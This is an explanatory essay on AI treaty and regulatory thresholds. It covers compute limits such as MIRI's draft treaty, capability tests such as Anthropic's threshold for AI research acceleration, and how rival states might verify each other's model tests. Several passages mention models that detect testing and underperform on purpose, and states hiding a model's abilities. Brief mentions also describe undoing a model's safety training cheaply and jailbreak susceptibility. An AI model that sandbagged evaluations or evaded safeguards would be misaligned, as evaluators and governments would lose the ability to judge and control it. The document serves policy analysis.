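President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order did not explain either number, and both applied only until the Commerce Department defined its own criteria. No known model had reached 10^26 at the time, so the higher threshold applied only to future models. Biological models probably got a lower threshold because they are much smaller than language models, and a threshold of 10^26 would have missed them all. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

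California also uses 10^26. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the act applies to large developers that have trained or are training a model above that level and had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year. Legislators probably took the compute figure from the federal order. A California State Assembly committee added the revenue test, originally set at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups.

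The combination leaves out some models that might be risky. DeepSeek's models fell below the threshold in 2025, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out, even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack or talk out of their safety rules than comparable American models. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth of the threshold compute. California's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

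LawAI, a legal research institute, had warned California's advisers that a threshold can end up covering large models that have turned out to be harmless while missing smaller ones that have become dangerous. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, the legislature nevertheless removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department will make recommendations in an annual report starting in 2027.

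Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. By contrast, the federal executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, contains no compute figure. It directs officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

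The administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models it covers. So as of December 2026, an American developer can tell from its own records whether California's law applies to a model, but it needs the government to tell it whether the federal framework does.

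### Why MIRI chose 10^24

None of these laws bans training runs, but MIRI's draft treaty, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, would ban many of them. It comes with a reason for each of its main numbers.

| Figure | What the draft requires | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | No new training run above this | Below the level where MIRI expects danger with current methods, with some room for progress |
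| 10^23 FLOP | No further training of an existing model above this | Nobody can recall published models, but governments can limit changes to them |
| 10^22 FLOP | Advance reporting, approval and monitoring above this | Models of this size have seemed harmless, and hobbyists won't reach it by accident |
| 16 H100s | Larger clusters only in monitored facilities | Too slow for a banned run, and more than individuals normally own |

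The most important of these numbers is 10^24, and MIRI acknowledges that little supports it. MIRI says "nobody knows" how high would be too high. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or a model that could do AI research by itself, either. MIRI compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard.

MIRI gives two further reasons for acting early. First, the leading models of 2025 already seemed close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they could no longer rule out that their models would substantially help a novice develop biological or chemical weapons. Second, MIRI imagines the treaty taking effect one or two years after it wrote the draft. By then, depending on the pace of algorithmic progress, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match one that would have taken 3 × 10^24 to 10^26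 FLOP at the time of drafting.

MIRI also considered how easily inspectors could detect a violation. This favours a higher limit, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 on 1,000. But MIRI chose to give detectability little weight. It would rather have a limit that is hard to police than one that it thinks might be too high.

The 10^23 FLOP limit on further training would have blocked the stage in which DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason, which took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. But if the compute needed for the same result falls to a third each year, developers could achieve it within the limit in about two years.

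To stop such progress from making the compute limits less effective, Scher and colleagues would restrict methods as well as compute. Any run above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, which MIRI expects to contain algorithms that existed before the agreement. If the list worked, a run of 10^24 FLOP ten years after the treaty took effect would achieve about as much as one on the day it took effect.

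This protection would require developers to hand over all their training code, give inspectors supervised access to their data and provide copies of the model on request. One of the main advantages of a compute limit is that outsiders can check it without seeing any of this.

The list also doesn't apply to runs below 10^22, which nobody would monitor. MIRI describes this as a second gamble, that secret improvements won't make such small runs dangerous. The hundredfold gap between 10^22 and 10^24 gives some idea of the margin. If secret research continued at the old pace, an unmonitored run just below 10^22 could match a 10^24 run using pre-treaty methods after about four years if efficiency tripled each year, or two years if it grew tenfold each year.

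The draft by Scher and colleagues attaches heavy consequences to these uncertain figures. Governments would assume that anyone who exceeded the limits without authorisation was trying to build a superintelligence. Supervised projects for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles could still go above 10^24.

A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same three FLOP figures, but this adds little support for them because both drafts come from the same organisation. The drafts differ more in the rules attached to the figures. Under the companion draft, a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP can go ahead if the international agency hasn't replied within 30 days, unless the agency extends the deadline. Under Scher and colleagues'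 draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, so either country can stop it by doing nothing. The companion's article on training also has no list of approved techniques.

The chip limit of sixteen H100s is loosely fixed. It is twice the number that the book called clearly safe, and a footnote to the companion draft says only that the higher number is probably still safe for some time. The disagreement is much wider outside MIRI, where *Keep the Future Human* proposes a limit of 10^27 FLOP.

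### Sixteen chips for 730 days

MIRI connects the chip limit to the training limit by pointing out that sixteen H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which would be "unprecedentedly long and might be detected".

The chips would take that long at full speed with 16-bit numbers. The same figure also follows from the more realistic assumptions in the notes to the draft, which are 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation. Other assumptions give quite different times.

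| Number format | Utilisation | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 100 per cent | 4 days | 1 year |
| 8-bit | 50 per cent (MIRI's assumption) | 7 days | 2 years |
| 8-bit | 40 per cent | 9 days | 2½ years |
| 16-bit | 40 per cent | 18 days | 5 years |

Scher and colleagues call their assumptions realistic but optimistic about the chips' performance, so an actual violator would probably need longer. Commercial training runs usually last two to four months, and Erben and colleagues cite a view that they are unlikely ever to last more than a year. In one year at MIRI's assumed rate, 16 H100s would do 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the amount the treaty bans.

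The 730 days in this example show that one small cluster is a poor way to cheat, but they are weak evidence about a government, which would have little reason to stop at 16 chips. Ten groups of 16 would cost about $5 million at MIRI's 2025 prices, and they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days if they could work together without losing speed. The draft forbids linking small groups in this way, but enforcing that would require finding them. Scher and colleagues expect the search to become quite difficult below 100 chips, and MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably.

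### Which reasons concern danger

Five kinds of reason lie behind these figures, and most of them favour a higher number.

| Reason | Where it matters most | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Catching today's leading models | The EU's 10^25 | Raises it as the leaders grow |
| Regulators' capacity | The advice to move to 10^26 | Raises it |
| Sparing small firms and ordinary users | MIRI's 10^22 and its limit of 16 H100s | Raises it |
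| Visibility to monitors | A minor consideration for MIRI | Raises it |
| Precaution | MIRI's 10^24 | Lowers it |

Of the reasons given for the numbers, only the argument from precaution depends on where danger begins. If researchers discovered that danger began at 10^23 FLOP, that argument would change. The others would not, because the EU's regulator would have no more staff, a run of 10^23 FLOP would be no easier to see from a satellite, and the same models would still be the most advanced.

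The other reasons have the advantage of being checkable, since anyone with good records can count the models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP or find out how many chips hobbyists own. That is enough to justify a reporting rule, but a ban needs a precautionary argument showing that the number is safe.

### Precaution as a calculation

MIRI's argument about the cliff can be written as a formula. The version below is an illustration, and its inputs are invented.

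Let t be the base-10 logarithm of the compute limit, so that t = 24 means 10^24 FLOP. Let f be the probability density, on the same scale, of the compute level where danger begins, so that f(t) is roughly the chance that danger begins within one tenfold step around t. Let b be the benefit the world loses for each tenfold cut in the limit. Let H be the harm if somebody trains a dangerous model. Assume developers always train up to the limit.

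Raising the limit by a small step d gains b × d in benefits and adds H × f(t) × d in expected harm. The step is worth taking as long as f(t) is smaller than b/H. The best limit is therefore where

f(t) = b/H

on the rising side of the curve. The two are equal again on the falling side, but that is the worst place nearby to stop, because most of the risk lies below it and further steps gain more than they add in harm.

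Suppose f is a bell curve with a mean of 27 and a standard deviation of 2, which means believing there is about a two in three chance that danger begins between 10^25 and 10^29 FLOP. If b/H is 0.05, meaning that a tenfold increase in the limit is worth a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the best limit is about 10^23.7 FLOP. If b/H is 0.01, the best limit is about 10^22.1 FLOP. Other beliefs give very different limits.

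| Beliefs about where danger begins | Best limit if b/H = 0.05 | Best limit if b/H = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 27, standard deviation 2 | 10^23.7 | 10^22.1 |
| Mean 27, standard deviation 1 | 10^25.0 | 10^24.3 |
| Mean 27, standard deviation 4 | 10^22.3 | 10^18.4 |
| Mean 30, standard deviation 2 | 10^26.7 | 10^25.1 |

The first three rows support MIRI's point about fog, since greater uncertainty about the same average lowers the limit. But with b/H at 0.05 and a standard deviation above 8, the probability is spread so thinly that no tenfold step carries a 5 per cent risk, and the formula gives no limit. A driver who thinks the cliff could be anywhere in the next thousand miles has little reason to brake now. MIRI's argument depends on the stronger belief that the cliff is fairly likely to be close.

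The formula can also be used in reverse, to find what a supporter of a given limit would have to believe. With the beliefs in the first row, a limit of 10^24 is best if b/H is about 0.065, and it leaves a 7 per cent chance that danger begins below the limit. Scher and colleagues call a 10 per cent risk of extinction unacceptable, so they are unlikely to accept 7 per cent. They must think that danger is much less likely to begin below 10^24 than this curve implies, at least with current methods. A limit of 10^27 would be best only if b/H were about 0.2, with even odds that danger begins below it. Its supporters presumably expect danger to begin at a much higher level of compute than the curve implies.

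The bell curve also doesn't account for the evidence from models already trained with well over 10^24 FLOP. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B and published the model in 2024, and nothing like the catastrophe that MIRI fears has followed. MIRI also says that the leading models of 2025 weren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense. So for the methods of that time, f should be close to zero up to at least 10^25.5, and the formula would put the limit no lower than that. This also rules out the strangest entry in the table, 10^18.4, which a single H100 at full speed would exceed within an hour.

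The 38-fold gap between MIRI's limit and the compute Meta used makes more sense as an allowance for better methods, since uncertainty about the cliff doesn't explain it. The gap would cover a little over three years of progress if efficiency improves threefold a year, or about 19 months if it improves tenfold a year. On this reading, the 10^24 figure depends most on the rate of algorithmic progress, for which serious estimates range from about threefold to about 60-fold a year.

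The reassurance from existing models is also limited. MIRI points out that tests may miss some of what a model can do, and people can improve an old model with further training. The reassurance also depends on what counts as danger. Singer and colleagues reported in November 2026 that AI models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. For someone worried mainly about cyberattacks, the danger may already have begun, though H would be far smaller than for extinction and b/H correspondingly larger.

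Two governments could agree on every probability in the calculation and still want different limits. If one put b/H at 0.05 and the other at 0.01, their limits would differ by a factor of about 37, based on the first row of the table. Better measurements could narrow a disagreement about f, but b/H also depends on how much each government values faster growth, military advantage and the lives of future people.

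## Basing the threshold on tested capabilities

Governments that disagree about how much compute makes a model dangerous could test the models instead. A capability threshold is a specified level of ability, measured by tests, at which a rule applies. It could replace a compute threshold, work alongside one, or provide evidence for setting one.

### One model under three treaties

Suppose the parties to a treaty have agreed that a model is too dangerous if it can complete more than 50 per cent of a set of AI research tasks that would each take a skilled person a week. A developer trains a model called Heron with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it completes 60 per cent of the tasks.

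A treaty could ban every model that scores above 50 per cent, however little compute went into it. Heron would be illegal under this ban, but its developer might not find out until the run was over. Other governments might never find out, because without a compute rule they would have no list of large runs to investigate. They would have to test every new model or find another way to choose which ones to test. The campaign group PauseAI has proposed a partial version of this ban. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), the proposal would cover models that developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4, as well as those above 10^25 FLOP. PauseAI concedes that capabilities are hard to predict and that the capability criterion may be hard to enforce.

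Another treaty uses compute only to trigger testing. If the trigger is 10^24 FLOP, the developer has to submit Heron for testing, and the treaty stops it because of its score. A model of the same size that scored 10 per cent could go ahead, whereas MIRI's limit of 10^24 would ban both. If the trigger is 10^25, nobody has to test Heron. The parties therefore still need a compute figure, but it is easier to justify than the figure in a ban. It has to be low enough that dangerous models are unlikely to fall below it, and setting it lower than necessary mainly wastes testers' time.

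Scholefield and colleagues recommend this design. Under their treaty, auditors would examine any model above a compute threshold, along with its developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) gives compute a similar role in deciding who may use a model. Compute would set a minimum level of restriction, and tests for dangerous capabilities would determine which models need the tightest controls.

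A third treaty bans runs above a compute limit and uses tests to keep the limit up to date. Suppose the limit starts at 10^25 FLOP, which makes Heron's run legal. At the next review, the parties learn that 5 × 10^24 FLOP was enough to cross the danger line. They have to set the new limit below that, because methods will keep improving until the following review. If Heron's developer was about as efficient as anyone could be, the highest limit that stays safe until then is 5 × 10^24 FLOP divided by the factor by which methods are expected to improve.

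| Time until the next review | If efficiency triples each year | If efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| One year | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |

Both intervals come from real proposals. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty whose parties would meet at least once a year to review the limit, while Heim and Koessler suggested revisions as often as every couple of months. Frequent reviews allow a much higher limit, but they don't solve the problem of Heron itself, which already exists. Its developer broke no rule, and other developers could use its outputs to train smaller models.

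### From a threat to a pass mark

All three treaties depend on the 50 per cent line. Somebody has to set that line by describing a threat, working out what ability a model would need to make the threat real, finding a test for that ability, choosing a pass mark, and leaving a margin for error. The automation of AI research is a good example because Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reached its own threshold for it in 2026 while outsiders were checking.

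AI could speed up AI research so much that dangers such as new weapons develop before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets a threshold for this threat. It is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

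An ability short of full replacement matters because AI could speed up research long before it could replace every researcher. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for AI research among the changes since February.

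Testing whether the pace of AI progress has doubled is harder than giving a model an exam. Anthropic defines a doubled pace as one year's progress matching two years' at the earlier rate. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year. So even this capability threshold depends on estimates of algorithmic progress, which researchers dispute.

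Anthropic reported in August that the acceleration was below the threshold, a factor of 2. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in an unredacted version of the report. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean that effective compute grew about 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2. It is hard to believe that danger begins between those two numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

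The last step is to decide how much measurement error to allow for. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest checking whether the average estimate is below the threshold or, more strictly, whether the upper end of the confidence interval is below it. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they want a larger study to narrow it.

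Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the central estimate from METR's assessment of Anthropic in October as roughly double the earlier pace, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3. Under the stricter rule, Anthropic had failed to show that it was below the threshold of 2, because the interval extended above it. A government that wanted proof of a violation would find none, because the interval also extended below 2. Two governments could therefore share all their data and still disagree about whether a developer had broken a treaty, unless they had settled the burden of proof beforehand.

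Experts who followed the case closely disagreed. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not done so by mid-July. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

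### The thresholds people have drawn so far

Meeting Anthropic's threshold commits the company to plans such as ambitious security research, detailed logs of all critical AI development, and outside review of its risk reports, but it doesn't prohibit anything. Other companies have similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and capability thresholds are one of the features they share.

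The Frontier Model Forum regards capability thresholds as a compromise between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. A risk threshold, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given number of deaths, would be closest to what people care about. Aviation regulators use such limits because they have long records of how aircraft fail, but nobody has comparable records for advanced AI.

The companies have not agreed on where the thresholds should be or how to measure them. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has two levels of threshold in some areas. A model that reaches the lower, "tracked" level gets further assessment and precautions before it reaches the "critical" one, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end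 acceleration of its AI research. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) pointed out that the model's documentation marked both critical levels for AI research as not reached. Only weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold. Google's research may have sped up less than Anthropic's, or the two companies may be measuring different things. Governments would need a common scale to find out which.

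Companies can also change what a threshold commits them to. Anthropic's earlier policy required it to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, argues in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep. Competitive pressure is a good reason not to rely on voluntary thresholds, and it supports a treaty that binds all the leading developers at once.

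At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and 27 countries and the European Union said they intended to do the same. Partly in response, Raman and colleagues recommended setting a threshold where AI makes a harmful outcome substantially more likely, rather than waiting until the risk is severe. By "substantially" they mean more than a barely detectable increase.

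Raman and colleagues would be more cautious about models that anyone can download, because a developer can't withdraw them later. They suggest, as one option, setting the threshold for these models halfway to the ability of a human expert. They also warn against judging each new model only by how much risk it adds beyond existing models. If each model were slightly more dangerous than the last, the total risk could grow without any single model crossing a threshold. Their baseline would include what people can do without AI, for example with an internet search.

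At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries endorsed a broader set of five red lines. These covered AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people to develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers about any of this. The agreement is encouraging because the signatories came from the countries whose cooperation a treaty would most need. But the red lines have no tests or pass marks. They also limit AI research differently from Anthropic's threshold, because a company could double the pace of its research without crossing a red line if humans approved every step.

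The European Commission has asked outside experts for ways to identify the AI Act's "high-impact capabilities" directly, instead of presuming them from compute. Since the Act defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, a test would show how a model ranks among its competitors. Negotiators who wanted to ban dangerous models would still have to decide which rank, if any, was dangerous.

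### What a capability threshold does better

The best argument for testing capabilities is that a threshold based on them still restricts the same capabilities when methods improve. Suppose better algorithms let somebody reproduce Heron with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. A compute limit of 10^24 would allow it, but a capability threshold of 50 per cent would still forbid it. The same holds if the developer gets the improvement from extra training at the end or from letting the model reason for longer. Negotiators could also explain the threshold to their governments more easily, since "able to do a week of AI research unaided" describes something people might reasonably fear.

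This advantage depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. A model with a 10 per cent chance of completing a task on each independent attempt has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20. Scholefield and colleagues note that even rewording a question can significantly affect scores. Ansari points out that much of a model's ability can also come from the surrounding software, which gives it tools and a memory. A treaty would therefore have to specify how many attempts, which tools and how much inference compute testers should use. This would bring back some of the arbitrary numbers that a capability threshold seemed to remove.

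Testers would also need to decide which version of the model to examine. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid this training in one of Meta's downloadable models for less than $200 of compute. Raman and colleagues recommend that some thresholds ignore such safeguards because people can easily get around them.

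Even a well-run test may not measure the danger. The researcher Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, says that a model that can't answer biology questions probably can't help a beginner make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them may not be able to help either. He suggests first deciding what evidence would persuade policymakers to act, then designing tests to produce it. His example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could do the work with a model's help. Such a trial would be much more convincing than an exam, but also slower and more expensive.

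Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove a model dangerous. Miotti and Wasil, who drafted an AI treaty, would make developers provide positive evidence that it is safe. Their rule is better suited to a treaty meant to prevent catastrophe, because a failure to prove danger may only mean that the tests were poor. But it is also much harder to satisfy. The AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, has said that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe.

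A pass mark is therefore partly a convention, just as a compute limit is. Nothing special happens when research runs at 2 times its former speed instead of 1.9, or when a model completes 50 per cent of a set of tasks instead of 48. Experts could set either threshold slightly too high, but a misplaced pass mark would still separate models by the capability that worried them. A compute limit might not, because it can fail to predict a particular model's abilities, and the capabilities it corresponds to can change as methods improve.

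### Tests wear out

Once models do very well on a test, it can no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one. Researchers call this saturation, and it can happen quickly. In January 2025 Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, and reported a best score of 8 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 per cent with the help of tools, which probably account for part of the rise. If negotiators had chosen a pass mark of 50 per cent in early 2025, it would have looked hard to reach, but a publicly available model scored well above it within two years.

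The exam mostly measures academic knowledge and reasoning, so crossing 50 per cent would not have shown that a model was dangerous. Tests written for particular dangers also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated by August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. Tests provide the most useful evidence when models fail them, because failure gives governments some reason to think the models are safe in that respect. Governments need a harder test to learn more once models pass.

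Without a test that current models fail, evaluators have to rely on less direct evidence, which in Anthropic's case included trends in overall capability. Zinner points out that these trends lag, because the research that produced a new model is over before its scores appear. Anthropic has admitted that in the past it noticed an acceleration in its own progress only afterwards. Anthropic also says in its policy that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company can fill in those details later, but if a treaty left them open, the parties would have to argue about what counts as a violation after one had already happened.

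A partial solution is to set the pass mark on a scale that combines many tests, like the one Ho and colleagues built. Testers could add harder tests as the old ones saturated without changing the pass mark. But the scale measures general ability, so a model designed for one dangerous purpose could have a low overall score. Negotiators could also schedule new tests in advance, but agreeing on each one would give any party dissatisfied with the treaty another chance to delay.

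### Testing before the run is over

The timing of tests is a more serious problem for a treaty. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Google announced it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being. If the main danger is misuse by the public, a developer can safely discover it after training and restrict access. But spies could still steal the model. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate AI research, developers should be able to protect their models even against thieves backed by the most capable states. Developers need that protection in place before tests show it is necessary.

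Testing during training would give earlier warning. The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a run. It also called for a safety margin of about sixfold, so that a model would set off a warning at roughly a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began. The margin has to be larger than the interval between tests. If a model only just avoids the warning at one test, its effective compute will have grown fourfold by the next, to about two-thirds of the danger level.

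For Heron, the method would put a test at 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the way through the run. If the partly trained model already completed 30 per cent of the research tasks, the parties could require a halt or more frequent tests. But a model may look weaker during training than it will soon be, as DeepSeek-R1 would have before the late stage in which it learned to reason. Testers would have to give a copy of the model a quick version of that later training, which adds expense and delay and might not bring out every capability that the full version would. Some models may also detect that they are being tested and underperform, a possibility that Google examined when it assessed Gemini 4 Argon.

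Developers can also forecast a large model's scores before training it, by training a series of small models with the same recipe. But if forecasts for single tasks are off by 18 percentage points, as Owen's were on average, a cautious regulator that wants to block models scoring above 50 per cent would have to refuse any run with a forecast above 32 per cent. Some dangerous models would still get through, because many errors are larger than the average, and because when small models all fail a task, their scores are little help in predicting when a larger one will succeed.

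Anthropic's threshold already allows for forecasts, since the company can meet it by either observing or expecting a doubled pace. This lets a safety rule apply before the dangerous model exists, as a ban would need to. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to Zinner, this included forecasts for future models. Rival governments would have even stronger reasons to keep such evidence secret.

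How much these methods help depends on how quickly the danger could grow between tests. If it grows gradually, frequent tests with a wide margin could stop a run in time, and tests would be scheduled by the amount of compute used. If it grows suddenly, the first test to detect it might come too late, and governments would need a limit on the run itself, as MIRI proposes.

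## Whether rival states could trust each other's capability tests

Suppose a Chinese laboratory trained Heron, the imaginary model from the treaty examples, and American officials have to check whether it can complete more than 50 per cent of the AI research tasks. (A Chinese test of an American model would raise the same problems.) Plutonium weighs the same whether or not its owner cooperates, but a model's score depends on how people run it and question it, so China would have several chances to hide what Heron can do. Testing could also expose information unrelated to the treaty to the Americans in several ways.

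### From choosing the task to sharing the score

The two governments first have to agree on the tasks. China could press for ones that it already knows Heron does badly. The Americans could learn from the bargaining, since a task that China resists may be one that Heron does well, but their own proposals would show China which abilities worry them most. Neither side could point to an accepted standard. NIST, the American standards agency, is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives people with a task.

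China then has to prove that the model being tested is the one it uses, because it could submit a weaker one. The usual proposal relies on a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the code. If secure hardware calculates a hash of Heron's parameters and software during the test, and again when Heron is in use, inspectors can check that the two codes match without seeing the model. The Americans would learn little except where and when Heron runs.

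In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged that researchers had mostly solved this problem in principle, but that a working system was one to four years away and existing chips might not withstand tampering by a capable state. Some companies are building trial versions. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes its own pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips and a testbed run by another firm, Lucid Computing. At Lucid, a government-funded team tries to break the mechanisms and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo makes this kind of hardware, so it would benefit if governments wanted it.

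Matching hashes show that two copies of a model are the same, but they can't show that China has no other, better model. Hashes can also differ for innocent reasons, because developers often adjust a model between an outside test and its release. A tamper-proof record of changes might show that the adjustment was small. The Americans would have to rely on spying to look for a hidden model. A very capable model at work across an economy would be hard to miss, but *Mechanisms to Verify* singles out cyber operations and AI research as uses that spies might not detect, and Heron's test is about AI research.

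The two sides' interests conflict most directly over access to the model. If China hands over a copy, the Americans can keep it. If China runs Heron on its own computers and lets the Americans send questions over a network, China sees every question and controls which model answers. American inspectors could sit beside the Chinese engineers, which would need no new technology, but the inspectors might see much more than the test.

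The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes two ways around this. The first is confidential computing, in which both governments review the testing code, then China supplies the model and the Americans supply the questions. The hardware keeps each side's material from the other and releases only the result. The board warns that this is unlikely to be secure against every state. In late 2024, Nvidia's version for the H100 also worked on only one chip at a time. By the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, Heron would have about 200 billion parameters, far too many to fit on one H100. The second option is a neutral data centre that both governments build and guard together.

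Once they have access, the testers have to bring out Heron's best performance, and China has no reason to help. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, with a prompt that its developer, Z.ai, had published for mathematics problems. The prompt mostly told the model how to lay out its answers, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores on the mathematics tests were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. Z.ai wanted its model to do well, whereas a government hoping for a low score would withhold such prompts, along with its best software tools and methods of further training. If the Americans insisted on having them, they would learn some of the laboratory's most valuable secrets.

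Finally, somebody has to score the answers and tell both governments the result. If the Americans report only that Heron completed 52 per cent of the tasks, China can't check the marking and may accuse them of rigging it. If the Americans release the questions and answers, they can't use the test again. Agreeing on the scoring code in advance would help, but scores also vary when nobody cheats. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent in early July 2026. A joint British and American report two weeks later gave it 24 per cent, probably because of some difference in setup. If the treaty's pass mark had been 23 per cent, the model's legality would have depended on which report was used.

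### Why a low score proves less than a high one

If the model Heron completes 60 per cent of the tasks in a capability test, it can do those tasks, unless it had already seen the answers or a person secretly helped. China would have little reason to inflate the score in either way under a treaty that bans capable models. A score of 20 per cent is harder to interpret. Heron may be unable to do the other tasks, the testers may have run it badly, or somebody may have made it underperform. Harack and colleagues therefore treat any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

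A low score is less reassuring the more often the test would miss a dangerous model. Suppose a model under the line always gets a low score, and the Americans initially think there is an even chance that Heron is over the line.

| Share of dangerous models that the test would miss | Chance that Heron is over the line after a low score |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 33 per cent |
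| 90 per cent | 47 per cent |

In the last row, the Americans have learned almost nothing from the test. But they can't know which row they are in, because the share depends partly on how hard China is trying to hide something. A high score would settle the question in every row.

Even if nobody cheats, testers can miss an ability by making too few attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, all ten attempts would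 fail about 35 per cent of the time, and the testers might then have concluded that it couldn't complete the attack.

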